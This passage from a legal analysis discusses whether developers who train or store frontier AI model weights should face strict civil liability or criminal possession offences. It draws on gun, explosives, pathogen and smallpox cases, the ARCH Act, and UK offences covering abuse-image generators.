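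The claim in *Bridges* was for negligence, so the decision weighs even more heavily against strict liability. A court that won't require gun owners to lock up their guns is unlikely to hold them liable when the guns were well secured. However, the court was concerned about burdening everyone who lawfully keeps a gun at home, and that concern applies less to the weights of a frontier model, which few people keep at home. The anthrax in *United States v. Stevens* is a closer match for those weights, and the court in that case did recognise a duty to guard against theft. But the duty was to take reasonable care, so even this more favourable precedent supports only liability for negligence.

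### Would reasonable care have been enough?

On 2 January 1979, the American Cyanamid Company loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic chemical used to make plastics and acrylic fibres, into a railway tank car in Louisiana. The car leaked in a rail yard near Chicago. The railway that ran the yard had to pay for the decontamination and sued the shipper. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (1990), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the shipper was not strictly liable. Judge Richard Posner wrote the opinion, which Sykes (2007) describes as standard teaching in American tort courses.

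Posner reasoned that tank cars do not leak if people maintain and inspect them properly. If care would have prevented the accident, the threat of negligence liability is enough to encourage care, and strict liability is unnecessary. He also insisted that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not substances, so the danger of acrylonitrile did not in itself make shipping it abnormally dangerous.

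Both points make strict liability for training harder to justify. Tests may show that a model can help design a pathogen, but that is a fact about the model, just as toxicity is a fact about acrylonitrile. The claimant would still have to show that training or storing the model is abnormally dangerous even when the developer takes reasonable care. The developer can take many precautions, such as cutting the test environment off from the internet, encrypting the weights, limiting who may copy them and stopping a run at the first sign of trouble. On Posner's approach, the Hugging Face breach looks like a negligence case, since a stronger sandbox or an earlier decision to stop would probably have prevented it.

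Posner's approach leaves room for strict liability where reasonable care cannot prevent the harm. Thieves working for a foreign state might get through any defences a private company could reasonably build, or a model might behave in a way that no existing test could have predicted. How often either would happen is an empirical question. A company that proves it did everything possible and the model still got out shows that it was not negligent, but it also gives the other side its best evidence that the activity is abnormally dangerous.

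### The dispute among scholars

Weil has developed the fullest case for strict liability. He has acknowledged that treating software development as abnormally dangerous would significantly extend existing law, but he thinks it follows from the doctrine's rationale if advanced systems carry a real risk of catastrophe. In a July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, which Ramakrishnan discusses at length, Weil argues that negligence does not cover some failures caused by emergent model behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. A claimant must identify a precaution the defendant should have taken, and in these cases there is none to identify. Weil concludes that a careful developer would not be liable in negligence for such a failure, even if the developer should never have started.

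Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong about the law, because going ahead with an activity that nobody can make safe may itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court accepted that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could likewise find that a developer should not have built or released a model whose behaviour it could not control.

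Ramakrishnan seems to have the stronger doctrinal argument, but in practice Weil's worry is more serious for training than for release. The drug company in *Lance* had put its product on the market. To find a training run negligent, a jury would have to decide that the company should not have carried out an experiment when nobody knew what the resulting model could do, and perhaps when all its competitors were doing the same. Few jurors would feel confident about that, and the victim would bear the burden of proof.

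*I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) also supports strict liability, starting from the admission by AI's creators that they do not know what their technology can do, for good or ill. This describes training better than release, because developers know least about a model before anyone has tested it. But the Third Restatement requires a foreseeable and highly significant risk, and not knowing how large a risk is does not show that it is large. Henson also applies the doctrine mainly to uses of AI, just as the Oregon judges thought it should apply to the use of guns.

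Porcaro compares advanced AI to blasting and to nuclear waste, which remain hazardous however careful people are. Nuclear waste may be the most useful analogy in this debate for stored model weights, because nobody wants to use the waste and the danger lies in having to keep it. But the analogy is imperfect because a company can switch a model off, while waste is radioactive all the time.

Ramakrishnan's other objections concern the more modest proposal to limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. He argues that even this version would have trouble meeting the requirement that the activity not be in common usage. As dangerous capabilities spread and many developers around the world can produce models that have them, it becomes hard to say that producing such models is uncommon. In April 2026, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted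 that Chinese open models would match the hacking abilities of his company's newest model within a year and a half.

This objection is only partly convincing. Fifty companies training dangerous models would still be a small number of people by the standard the Restatement applied to explosives. The spread of open weights is a bigger problem. If anyone with a rented computer can fine-tune a downloaded model to be good at hacking, then training dangerous models (including fine-tuning them) could become common. The developers who started it would then escape strict liability because so many others had joined in. That result is odd, but it follows from the doctrine, which for the same reason does not treat driving as abnormally dangerous even though it kills a great many people.

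A stronger objection is that it is hard to draw a line between capabilities that are abnormally dangerous and those that aren't. Ramakrishnan imagines three models: one that can attack critical infrastructure by itself, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that can find them only in simple code. The first capability may be abnormally dangerous, but it is unclear whether the other two are. They differ in how much harm they are likely to cause, and a court that sorts them on that basis is doing roughly what it would do in a negligence case, less openly. Ordinary abilities are an even bigger problem, because a model that sends emails very efficiently helps a criminal spread malware, yet nobody would call sending emails abnormally dangerous.

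The Alaskan judges treated explosives as a category so that they didn't have to ask how dangerous each store was. Legislatures can do the same for models, and the line they draw need not reflect a fundamental difference between them. It will include some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability doesn't account for benefits to outsiders, which could matter a good deal once defenders need powerful hacking models as much as attackers do. However, he is thinking mainly of released models, and outsiders gain less from a model that its developer hasn't released.

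In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) would apply negligence, products liability, strict liability or new legislation to different uses of AI and different kinds of harm. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) argues against strict liability across the board and prefers tailored legislation for catastrophic harm. A narrow rule about theft would fit with either view. According to *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*, the Legal Priorities Project, a research group, has recommended strict liability for malicious use of exfiltrated systems, meaning those copied out without permission. Under such a rule, a court would not have to find that training is abnormally dangerous, and the rule would apply directly to the case in which *Burkett* and *Rickards* would leave victims with nothing.

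### A legislature can overrule the gun cases

Courts generally refused to hold gun makers strictly liable for shootings, but in 1990 the District of Columbia Council passed a law that did. It makes any manufacturer, importer or dealer of an assault weapon or machine gun strictly liable if the weapon goes off in the District and injures or kills someone. The victim does not have to prove fault or a defect.

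The statute is a useful model for drafting a training rule. It identifies defendants by what they made or dealt in, and it makes them liable only when somebody has been hurt. It does not require the manufacturer to have sold the weapon, so a company could be liable for a machine gun stolen from its factory, provided that the injury "proximately results" from the discharge. The manufacturer could still contest causation. An AI statute could use the same structure and make the developer of a certain class of model liable.

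The law's later history is less encouraging. The District and an individual victim of gun violence sued the major manufacturers in 2000. A trial court dismissed the case in 2002, but in 2005 the District's highest court let individuals, though not the government, proceed under the statute, as reported in JURIST's *DC appeals court reinstates suit against gun manufacturers* (2005). On 26 October of that year, Congress enacted a law to protect the gun industry, according to the Justice Department's *Lawson v. Beretta USA Corp* brief. The new law applied to both pending and future cases, so the court had to dismiss the suit, as *D.C. lawsuit against gun manufacturers is dismissed* recounts. If a state imposed strict liability on AI developers, Congress could likewise cancel the law, even for people who had already sued.

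### The ARCH Act

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published a bill for state legislatures to adopt. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would settle most of the doctrinal argument by statute. Section 5(a) classifies "the development, training, and release of a frontier AI model" as an abnormally dangerous activity. Section 5(b) makes frontier developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes. Under section 5(c), a victim can recover full damages from any frontier developer that contributed to the model, and the developers can then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm.

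The bill sets a high threshold for catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes frontier development as ultrahazardous "only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm". A developer that trained a model, kept it for three years and deleted it without causing such harm would therefore owe nothing. Hugging Face would almost certainly have recovered nothing under section 5(b), because its losses appear to be far below the threshold.

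Suppose that thieves take the weights of an unreleased frontier model and use the model to make a pathogen that kills 300 people. The developer's lawyers would first point to the word "and" in section 5(a) of the bill, which treats development, training *and* release as "an" activity, in the singular. Their client did only the first two. They could also cite the summary in which the institute promises to hold liable those who "develop and release" the most powerful systems, and expects the law to make models safer "before release". Judges have traditionally given a narrow reading to statutes that take away common-law defences, which would also help the developer.

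The victims would answer that section 5(a) only labels the activity and that section 5(b) creates the liability. Section 5(b) does not require release. It applies to a frontier AI developer, which the bill defines as someone who carried out a sufficiently large training run and who develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. A company with an unreleased model on its servers meets that definition. The developers who share liability include those who contributed by "designing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, or releasing" a model, so releasing is only one of several ways to contribute. The bill also requires some connection with the state that adopts it, but harm to a resident is enough, whether or not anyone made the model available there. Open-weight releases have a separate clause, which would be strange if release were already a condition of all liability.

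The victims have the better reading because the operative words cover a trained, unreleased model, while the developer's strongest points come from a declaration and a promotional summary. But the drafting is loose enough that a well-funded defendant would litigate it for years, and a court might well side with it.

Even if liability does not require release, the theft still makes the victims' claim harder. The bill expressly rules out only the defence that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, not the defence that a criminal stole the model and used it to kill people. The developer would argue that the thieves, not the model, caused the deaths, or that the theft broke the chain of causation, and the victims would rely on *Yukon Equipment*. The victims could not use the Act against the thieves, since only frontier developers are liable under it, though other laws would still apply.

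Section 5(a) is also odd because it makes frontier development abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law of this State", and the common law does not require a catastrophe for compensation. If a stolen model killed 20 people, too few for section 5(b), their families could argue that the legislature had declared the activity abnormally dangerous and that ordinary common-law strict liability followed. Section 8, which preserves common-law claims, would help them. The institute evidently did not intend this, given its summary and the title of section 5, which refers only to catastrophic harm. The "and" would matter much more in such a case, because the families would be relying on section 5(a) itself and the developer would never have released anything.

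The bill also allows a state's attorney general to seek an injunction and civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the harm involves critical infrastructure. Section 5 does not forbid anyone to train or keep a model, so these penalties do not seem to be an act-based rule. It is hard to see what a developer could have violated before a catastrophe, so an attorney general who learned of a dangerous model in storage would have trouble using the Act to do anything about it.

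A legislature that wanted to cover theft and accidents before release could fix the main gaps with a few small amendments. It could write "or" in section 5(a), state that liability does not depend on release, and provide that theft of the weights is no defence. It should also decide whether the families of 20 victims have a claim, rather than leave that question to the phrase about the common law.

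## Crimes of making or possessing a dangerous thing

Even with those amendments, the ARCH Act would not make a developer liable until its model hurt somebody. Some criminal laws apply before anyone is hurt. In the United States, for example, possessing an unregistered machine gun is a federal crime even if nobody ever fires it. An act-based rule on model weights would work in much the same way. The hardest question for such a rule is how much the holder must have known, and the cases on guns and grenades are a good guide to answering it.

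### The elements of a possession offence

A possession offence has to define the forbidden thing, and a legislature can do so by name, by what the thing can do, or by what it is for. The federal definition of a machine gun is based on what the weapon can do. It covers any weapon that fires more than one shot at a single pull of the trigger, or that someone could "readily" restore to that condition. An equivalent definition for model weights would specify an ability, such as helping a novice design a pathogen. A model whose refusals are all that stop it from giving such help might count as readily restorable.

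Prosecutors then have to prove possession, which roughly means having control of the thing and knowing that it is there. A person can control a thing without touching it, and two people can share control. In *Jenkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2020), an English driver gave a young woman a lift, discovered that she had a stun gun and insisted that she put it to one side. Police found it in his glove compartment. Magistrates convicted him, and he appealed on the question of whether he had possessed the stun gun. Many people at an AI company similarly have access to weights that they regard as somebody else's.

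The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, treats possession as a criminal act only if the person knowingly obtained the thing or knew they had it for long enough to get rid of it. The problem of unknowing possession has no counterpart in training a frontier model, because developers do that deliberately.

The prosecution may also have to prove that the defendant knew what kind of thing it was. An offence can be "strict" by not requiring some of this proof. Courts rarely convict a person who did not know the object existed. They more often convict without proof that the person knew some further fact, such as the object's legal status or its hidden features.

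Finally, the defendant may have a licence or a defence. A developer that had spent months training a model could hardly deny possessing it, so most trials would be about what the developer knew and whether it had permission.

### Grenades, a rifle and a torch

In *United States v. Freed* (1971), prosecutors charged the defendants with possessing hand grenades that were not registered to them. The trial judge dismissed the charges because the indictment did not allege guilty knowledge. The US Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the government did not have to prove the defendants knew the grenades were unregistered, since a person would hardly be surprised to learn that possessing hand grenades "is not an innocent act".

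Justice William Brennan wrote separately to explain how limited the ruling in *Freed* was. The crime had three elements: the defendants possessed certain items, the items were grenades, and the grenades were unregistered. Prosecutors still had to prove that the defendants knew the first two. A developer that knew its model could help novices make pathogens, but wrongly believed that its licence covered the model, would be in the same position and would probably be guilty. The Court did not decide what should happen to someone who does not know that the thing is a grenade.

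That question came up in *Staples v. United States* (1994). Federal agents found an AR-15 rifle in Harold Staples's home. An AR-15 normally fires one shot per pull of the trigger, but somebody had filed away a metal stop and fitted parts from the military M-16, and the rifle fired automatically when the agents tested it. Staples testified that it had never done so for him. The trial judge refused to tell the jury that it could convict Staples only if he knew the rifle could fire automatically. Staples received five years' probation and a $5,000 fine.

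The Supreme Court reversed the decision. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that guns, unlike grenades, are so common that owning one does not alert a person to strict regulation. About half of American homes had one. He also took the ten-year maximum sentence as a sign that Congress had not meant to punish the ignorant. Thomas added that "strict liability" is a misnomer for such offences, because even the strictest usually require the defendant to know that the thing is dangerous. For example, a person who ships acid but honestly believes it is distilled water is not guilty of shipping acid without the right papers.

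*Staples* would help a developer that did not know what its weights could do. Thomas worried that a rifle could wear down into an automatic weapon without its owner knowing, and a stored model can likewise become more dangerous without its developer noticing. But a frontier developer is a less sympathetic defendant than a rifle owner, because few companies train such models and none would be surprised that the government regulates the work. A court might therefore require proof only that the developer knew it was training a frontier model, not that it knew about the dangerous ability. The longer the prison sentence, the less likely a court would be to accept that. Congress could settle the matter by expressly removing the knowledge requirement, as Thomas acknowledged.

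British courts have been much harsher. Police found Danny Deyemi and James Edwards with an electrical stun gun, which they said they thought was a torch. The men pleaded guilty after the judge ruled that their belief was irrelevant, and then appealed. In *R v Deyemi* (2007), the Court of Appeal upheld the ruling because, it said, Parliament had intended a "draconian prohibition" on firearms. Prosecutors had to prove that the men possessed the object and that it was a prohibited weapon. According to a case summary from the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, prosecutors did not have to prove that the men knew or even could have known what it was.

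Other British cases are even closer to that of a developer who is mistaken about its model. The defendant in *R v Howells* (1977) bought a revolver that he honestly believed was an antique. He would not have needed a certificate for an antique, but the revolver was a modern fake, and the court upheld his conviction. A developer that honestly believed its model fell below a legal threshold would be making the same kind of mistake. In *R v Zahid* (2010), a man with prohibited ammunition had no defence even if he believed he was carrying something innocent. In *R v Gregory* (2011), the Court of Appeal described the rulings on this point as "consistent and numerous", though it also called the liability "strict (not absolute)". The defendant must still possess the object, so a defendant could deny possession if someone else had slipped a gun into their coat pocket.

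| Case | What the defendants said they did not know | Was that an excuse? | Developer in the same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Freed* | That their grenades were unregistered | No | Knows what the model can do but wrongly thinks it is licensed: probably guilty |
| *Staples* | That the rifle could fire automatically | Yes | Does not know of the dangerous ability: probably not guilty, unless the statute removes the excuse |
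| *Deyemi* | That the torch was a stun gun | No | Does not know of the dangerous ability, and perhaps could not have known: guilty |

The *Deyemi* rule is hard to justify for model weights. A developer can test a model thoroughly and still miss an ability that nobody discovers for another year, whereas a man who finds an odd-looking torch can examine it or leave it alone. Since the threat of prison cannot help the developer notice what no test reveals, it can only discourage the company from training the model, which some supporters of a ban would count as an advantage.

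Requiring actual knowledge has the opposite weakness, because a developer could protect itself by not testing. Thomas thought prosecutors could still prove knowledge, since juries can infer it from circumstances and an owner who fires an automatic weapon will immediately see what it is. A model may give no comparable sign. A legislature could make it an offence to train a frontier model without testing it, or let prosecutors prove recklessness, meaning that the developer knew of a serious risk and went ahead. Either approach would be less harsh than the strict liability in *Deyemi* and harder to evade than the knowledge requirement in *Staples*.

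### The British offence of making an image generator

Britain has already made it a crime to create or possess AI models for generating child sexual abuse images, under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The images were already illegal to produce or possess, but the models were not. Offenders were fine-tuning ordinary image models on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the results. According to the government's May 2026 factsheet on the Act, the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such material, discovered one web page with links to models that imitated 128 named victims.

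The Act makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating" these images, or for helping somebody to create them. Possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing is also an offence. A "thing" includes a program and "information in electronic form", which plainly covers weights. The maximum sentence is five years. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone has used the model to produce an image, so this is a fully act-based rule on training, although it mainly concerns fine-tuning.

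For people who possess or supply a model, the offence is stricter than the one in *Staples* but more lenient than the one in *Deyemi*. They have a defence if they prove that they did not know what the thing was and had no cause to suspect it. Someone who receives a model without asking for it also has a defence, provided they do not keep it for an unreasonable time.

The offence is probably not strict for people who make or adapt a model, even though they have no equivalent defence. The words "for use for" limit it to things made for a particular purpose, and a person who fine-tunes a model for that purpose normally knows it. British courts presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind unless Parliament has clearly excluded one, so they would probably read those words as requiring the developer to have had that purpose, though Parliament could have made this clearer.

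Further defences cover crime prevention and investigation, the intelligence services and the communications regulator, Ofcom. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, a government announcement, describes a separate power for ministers to authorise AI developers and charities to test models for this kind of misuse. Without that authorisation, a researcher who obtained a suspect model to study it could be committing the offence.

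The offence had not taken effect anywhere in the United Kingdom by late August 2026, when the Act still listed the English, Northern Irish and Scottish versions as prospective. In England and Wales, it takes effect on a day the Secretary of State chooses. There are therefore no convictions yet to show how courts will interpret it.

An American version would face constitutional objections that do not arise in Britain. In October 2026, Judge John Z. Lee of the Seventh Circuit held in *United States v. Anderegg* that the First Amendment protects the private possession at home of AI-generated abuse images that depict no real person (Gullon-Scott, 2026, *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain*). Lee seemed uneasy with the result and invited the Supreme Court to revisit its precedents. The case was about images, so it does not settle whether the Constitution protects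 the weights that produce them. Because the ruling concerns possession at home, it would also be of limited use to a company whose data centre holds a model capable of designing pathogens.

### Purpose and general-purpose models

The British offence works because the people it targets have an obvious purpose, which frontier developers do not have. A company that trains a model on biology because customers want help with biology has not made it "for use for" building weapons, even if the model learns something about pathogens along the way. The government promises in its factsheet that the image-generator offence "will not criminalise AI developers", and the wording of the Act supports that promise for companies that build general-purpose models.

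A purpose test copied into a law on biological weapons would therefore cover a terrorist who fine-tuned a downloaded model on virology papers, but not the company that trained the original. The test would still be useful, and it would fit well with the intent-based offence that *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes for people who knowingly bypass an AI agent's guardrails. Neither would cover the developer in the theft case, who trained a dangerous model for innocent purposes.

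Parliament used a different test in the same Act for models that make fake intimate images of adults. Section 99, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it a crime to make or supply such a model if a reasonable person would think the defendant had made it for that use. The maximum sentence is three years. Merely possessing one is not an offence under the section. Defendants have a defence if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the tool from making images of people without their consent.

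A reasonable-steps defence would suit general-purpose models better than a pure purpose test, because a developer could point to its safeguards and security. But it would also make liability depend on whether the developer was careful enough, which strict liability is supposed to avoid. The main difference from negligence would be that the developer had to prove it was careful.

A similar problem arose with documents in British terrorism law, which makes it an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords refused to apply this to information that people use for everyday purposes, since even a railway timetable could help somebody plan a bombing. Judges can separate a timetable from a bomb manual, but they could not separate the two kinds of information in a general-purpose model, because the same weights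 hold both.

The alternative is to define the crime by what a model can do, regardless of purpose, as the law does for machine guns. This would cover the frontier developer, but also a public health laboratory that used the same model to design vaccines. Such a law would need licences for legitimate users, and someone would have to decide which abilities count.

### The objections of Dubber and Ashworth

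Criminal law scholars have long been suspicious of possession offences. In *Policing Possession* (2001), Markus Dubber counted 153 of them in New York and found that they accounted for one in five prison and jail sentences the state's courts imposed in 1998. Dubber argues that possession has replaced vagrancy as the charge police use against people they consider dangerous. An officer needs no victim or witness, only a search that finds the item. Possession is also further from harm than an attempted crime, since an attempted murderer has tried to kill someone.

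In *The Unfairness of Risk-Based Possession Offences* (2011), Andrew Ashworth argues that it is unfair to punish people for harm that they do not intend and that will happen only if somebody later makes a wrongful choice. He thinks the law should normally treat people, including those who own something dangerous, as able to decide against wrongdoing. He has argued elsewhere that strict liability should not apply to any crime punishable by imprisonment.

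This is a serious problem for a rule about weights. Before a stored model can lead to injury from a pathogen, a thief has to steal the model, remove its refusals, use it successfully, make the pathogen and release it. The developer chooses none of those steps and may have spent heavily trying to prevent the theft.

Supporters of possession offences reply that punishing people only after they have done harm is useless against some dangers. Prison will not deter a terrorist who expects to die, and punishment cannot undo the deaths. The developer of an AI model is easier to find than the terrorist and has more to lose. A law that applies to the developer may be the last one that can prevent the harm.

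Supporters of liability for training can also point to the size of the possible harm. If keeping a certain model carried a one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths, the expected toll would be 100 deaths, far more than most crimes cause. Few people would oppose a ban on keeping a nuclear bomb at home, even if the owner promised not to use it. But nobody can currently measure this probability for AI models, and the same calculation makes almost any activity look intolerable if the imagined catastrophe is large enough.

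These replies make a good case for requiring a licence to train or hold the most dangerous models, but a much weaker one for imprisoning a developer over an ability it had no way of discovering in its model. The threat of punishment can prevent harm only when people can recognise the danger, and failing to foresee a harm is not blameworthy just because the harm is very grave.

Dubber's objection carries less weight when the defendants are a handful of rich companies than when they are poor people in New York. It would carry more weight if the same offence applied to anyone with a forbidden file, because the police would then have a reason to search many laptops. This is a reason to treat training a frontier model and holding a downloaded copy as different crimes, with different penalties.

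### Bills and draft treaties that would prohibit training

Proposals to ban training itself mostly target size or general ability, which avoids the problem of purpose. Senator Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, the most severe in Congress, has a maximum sentence of 20 years, twice the one that troubled the Supreme Court in *Staples*. Unless the bill expressly said that no guilty mind was needed, judges would probably require proof that the defendant knew about the features that made the system illegal.

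That could be difficult to prove for a system that is illegal only because someone could easily modify it, like a gun that can readily be restored to automatic fire. A mechanic can say how much work it would take to convert the gun, but a developer might not learn how easy a model was to modify until an outsider had done it.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would not prohibit training, although it is sometimes mentioned alongside such bans. It would require developers of the largest models to take part in a federal testing programme and forbid them to deploy a model without complying. Violations would carry a civil penalty of at least $1 million a day, with no prison term. A company that trained a model but did not deploy it would face little risk of a penalty. The Hawley–Murphy bill would create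 criminal liability, but that liability depends on hacking.

Draft treaties go further than either. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, well below what the largest models of 2023 required. Runs that modify an existing model would be capped at 10^23, so a developer could not avoid the limit by starting from somebody else's weights. *Keep the Future Human*, which also proposes strict liability for harm, would set a much higher cap of 10^27.

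A treaty of this kind binds governments, not companies, so each government would have to pass its own law against oversized training runs and choose the punishment. Other countries would put pressure on any that refused. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, forbids its members to make or stockpile chemical weapons and requires them to criminalize the same conduct by people under their jurisdiction. Until a government passed such a law for AI, a company in its territory that broke the treaty's limit might have committed no offence.

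An offence defined by the amount of computation would solve much of the *Staples* problem. A developer may not know what its model can do, but it knows roughly how much computing power it has paid for, and prosecutors could prove that knowledge with invoices and logs. However, the offence would then have little to do with whether a particular model is dangerous, since an enormous training run can produce a harmless one.

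### Copies, cloud hosts, employees and earlier downloads

A grenade is in one place at a time, but a company may run the same weights on thousands of machines and keep backups in several countries. If every copy were a separate offence, the maximum sentence would depend on how many copies the company kept, so a statute should count models instead. It should also say when a deletion is complete. In *R v Porter* (2006), the English Court of Appeal held that a man did not possess images he had deleted if he could no longer retrieve them. By that reasoning, a developer that destroyed every copy of its weights would no longer possess them, but one that encrypted them, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach, would still possess them as long as it had the key.

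Cloud companies need protection because they store other people's files without looking inside. The British image-generator offence exempts a provider that stores a forbidden model for a user, if the provider did not know what the model was when it arrived and removes it promptly on finding out. This exemption fits a finished file that a customer uploads better than a model that the customer trains on the provider's machines, because the trained model's weights are created there rather than uploaded. The provider would have to argue that the customer made the model and that the provider had no reason for suspicion. A law on frontier training would need to address this situation, because most developers rent at least some of their computing power.

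Employees could be liable for both making and possessing a model. An engineer who runs the training job may have "made" the model in the ordinary sense, and anyone who can copy the weights arguably has some control over them. The British Act does not exempt junior staff. It also makes directors and managers liable if they consented to the company's offence or knowingly let it happen, though mere inattention is not enough under that provision. For frontier models, a legislature could reasonably reserve prison for those who approved the run and any other staff who took a copy for themselves. A British company could not avoid liability by moving the work abroad, since the offence also covers what companies incorporated in the United Kingdom do overseas.

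The US Constitution forbids Congress to punish people for downloading a model before it was banned, but it does not stop Congress from punishing them for keeping the file after the ban. Possession continues from day to day, and Brennan noted in *Freed* that it makes no difference when the possession became illegal. He gave the example of someone who moves from a state where an item is legal to one where it is not.

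Many of these people would not know that the law had changed, and the Supreme Court has sometimes excused such ignorance. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), it overturned the conviction of a woman who had failed to register with the Los Angeles police as a convicted felon, because nothing would have alerted her to the duty. Someone who has forgotten about a model on an old hard drive is more like Lambert than like a man with a box of grenades.

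Governments that ban something people already own usually give them a grace period. When the US government reclassified bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, as machine guns in December 2018, it gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. The Supreme Court struck down the reclassification in 2024 for reasons unrelated to the deadline. Deleting a model file is easier than destroying a bump stock, and the owner loses less.

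If the law let people register their copies instead, it would also have to protect them from incriminating themselves. The Supreme Court objected to an earlier version of the gun register for that reason in 1968, and Congress responded by barring prosecutors from using a registration as evidence of offences the owner had already committed. Without similar protection, the people most likely to hold a dangerous model illegally would have the strongest legal defence for not registering it.

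## How the law controls possession of dangerous pathogens

Under American law, people who hold a listed dangerous germ without registering can be sent to prison. The law covers keeping a germ as well as selling or using one, so it is a close existing parallel to a licence regime for model weights. It also deals with the fact that a laboratory may learn that it holds something dangerous only after it has it, a problem AI developers share.

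### The list and the register

A select agent is a germ or toxin that the government considers a potentially severe threat to health. Congress ordered the present system in 2002, after the anthrax attacks of the previous year. The detailed rules are in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), part of an online edition of federal regulations. They list 44 agents and toxins, including Ebola virus, ricin and the bacterium that causes plague. They also cover modified versions of listed agents and genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, but not dead germs. A researcher may hold up to a gram of ricin or a milligram of botulinum toxin without registering.

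A laboratory needs a certificate of registration to possess a select agent, unless an exemption applies. The certificate covers particular agents, particular activities and one physical location, and it lasts at most three years. The Attorney General runs a security check on the laboratory's owners, the official responsible for compliance and every person with access. People have access if they could get hold of the agent, even if they never touch it. If the same definition applied to AI models, a company would need clearance for every engineer able to copy its weights.

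A laboratory must keep an inventory, record who enters, get approval before transferring a pathogen and report any theft or loss immediately, even if it recovers the pathogen. Inspectors can arrive without notice. For the most dangerous pathogens, the laboratory also needs at least three security barriers, and either a response force that can arrive within 15 minutes or barriers that will delay an intruder until help arrives. Staff who work unescorted with smallpox need a Top Secret clearance.

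Even a registered laboratory needs separate approval to carry out some experiments or possess their products. These experiments include giving a select agent resistance to a drug when that could make the disease harder to control, and combining the original SARS virus with the one that causes COVID-19. This approval requirement is close to an act-based rule on training. But a virologist knows in advance that a planned experiment will combine two viruses, while a developer planning a training run often cannot say which abilities the model will acquire.

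### Penalties for unregistered possession

Section 175 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Crimes and Criminal Procedure*) sets a maximum sentence of life in prison for knowingly possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon. Even without proof of a plan to attack anyone, a person can be imprisoned for up to ten years for knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies.

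Section 175b makes it a crime to knowingly possess a select agent without the required registration, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Some people, including fugitives, unlawful drug users and those convicted of a serious crime, may not possess one at all and face up to ten years if they do. Sending a select agent to an unregistered person is also a crime if the sender knew, or had reasonable cause to believe, that the recipient was unregistered.

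Most of these offences require knowledge, so unlike the British stun-gun offence, they are not strict. If courts followed Justice Brennan's reasoning about grenades, prosecutors would have to prove that a scientist knew what the germ was, but probably not that the scientist knew the registration was missing. The health department can also impose civil fines for breaking the rules. The regulation on fines does not mention knowledge, so a laboratory might be fined for a mistake that could not send anyone to prison.

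### The smallpox offence

In 2004 Congress created a separate offence for smallpox, section 175c. It forbids anyone to knowingly "produce, engineer, synthesize" or possess variola, the virus that causes smallpox, without the health secretary's authority. The minimum sentence is 25 years, even for someone who only stores the virus.

The ban on making variola, the virus that causes smallpox, matters because a criminal might not need to steal it. Only the United States and Russia keep official stocks, but Berger (2024) recounts how Canadian researchers told a World Health Organization committee in 2016 that they had synthesised horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, in six months for $100,000. A law against possession alone would apply to someone who made variola, but only once the virus existed. The 2004 offence also covers attempts and conspiracies, so prosecutors can act earlier.

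The virus was hard to define in law. The offence covers any virus that can cause human smallpox, and any "derivative" of variola major, the more dangerous form, that contains more than 85 per cent of the gene sequence of variola major or variola minor. Health officials worried that this definition might make criminals of scientists working with cowpox or vaccinia, related viruses used in vaccine research, because by at least one measure those viruses might pass the 85 per cent mark.

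The Justice Department's *Scope of the Definition of "Variola Virus"* (2008) concluded that a derivative must be something people made from variola major or its components, so a natural relative does not count, however similar its genes. A federal advisory board had already called for Congress to repeal the offence, arguing that scientists could not meaningfully define an agent by genetic similarity alone.

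Similarity would work even less well for model weights. A short fine-tuning run can remove a model's refusals while barely changing most of its weights, and two models trained separately can share a dangerous ability without having similar weights. Ancestry is more useful, because a law could cover every version derived from a forbidden model. That law would still miss a rival's unrelated model with the same ability.

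The smallpox law also rests on Congress's finding that there was "no legitimate reason" for a private company to have the virus without government permission. Few people would accept the same finding about a general-purpose model, because a model that can help design a pathogen may also be the best tool a company has for writing software.

### A laboratory that finds a listed agent

Hospitals sometimes acquire select agents by accident. For example, a hospital's laboratory might find plague bacteria in a blood sample from a patient with a fever. The hospital would then knowingly possess a select agent without being registered to do so.

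The rules exempt the hospital if it secures the sample, reports the discovery and, within seven calendar days of identifying the agent, either transfers the sample to a registered laboratory or destroys it. For the most dangerous agents, such as the plague bacterium, it must report immediately by telephone, fax or email, and then send a form within the same seven days. The hospital has 30 days to dispose of botulinum toxin and some staphylococcal toxins. A laboratory that receives a select agent to test its competence has 90 days. The health secretary can order different arrangements.

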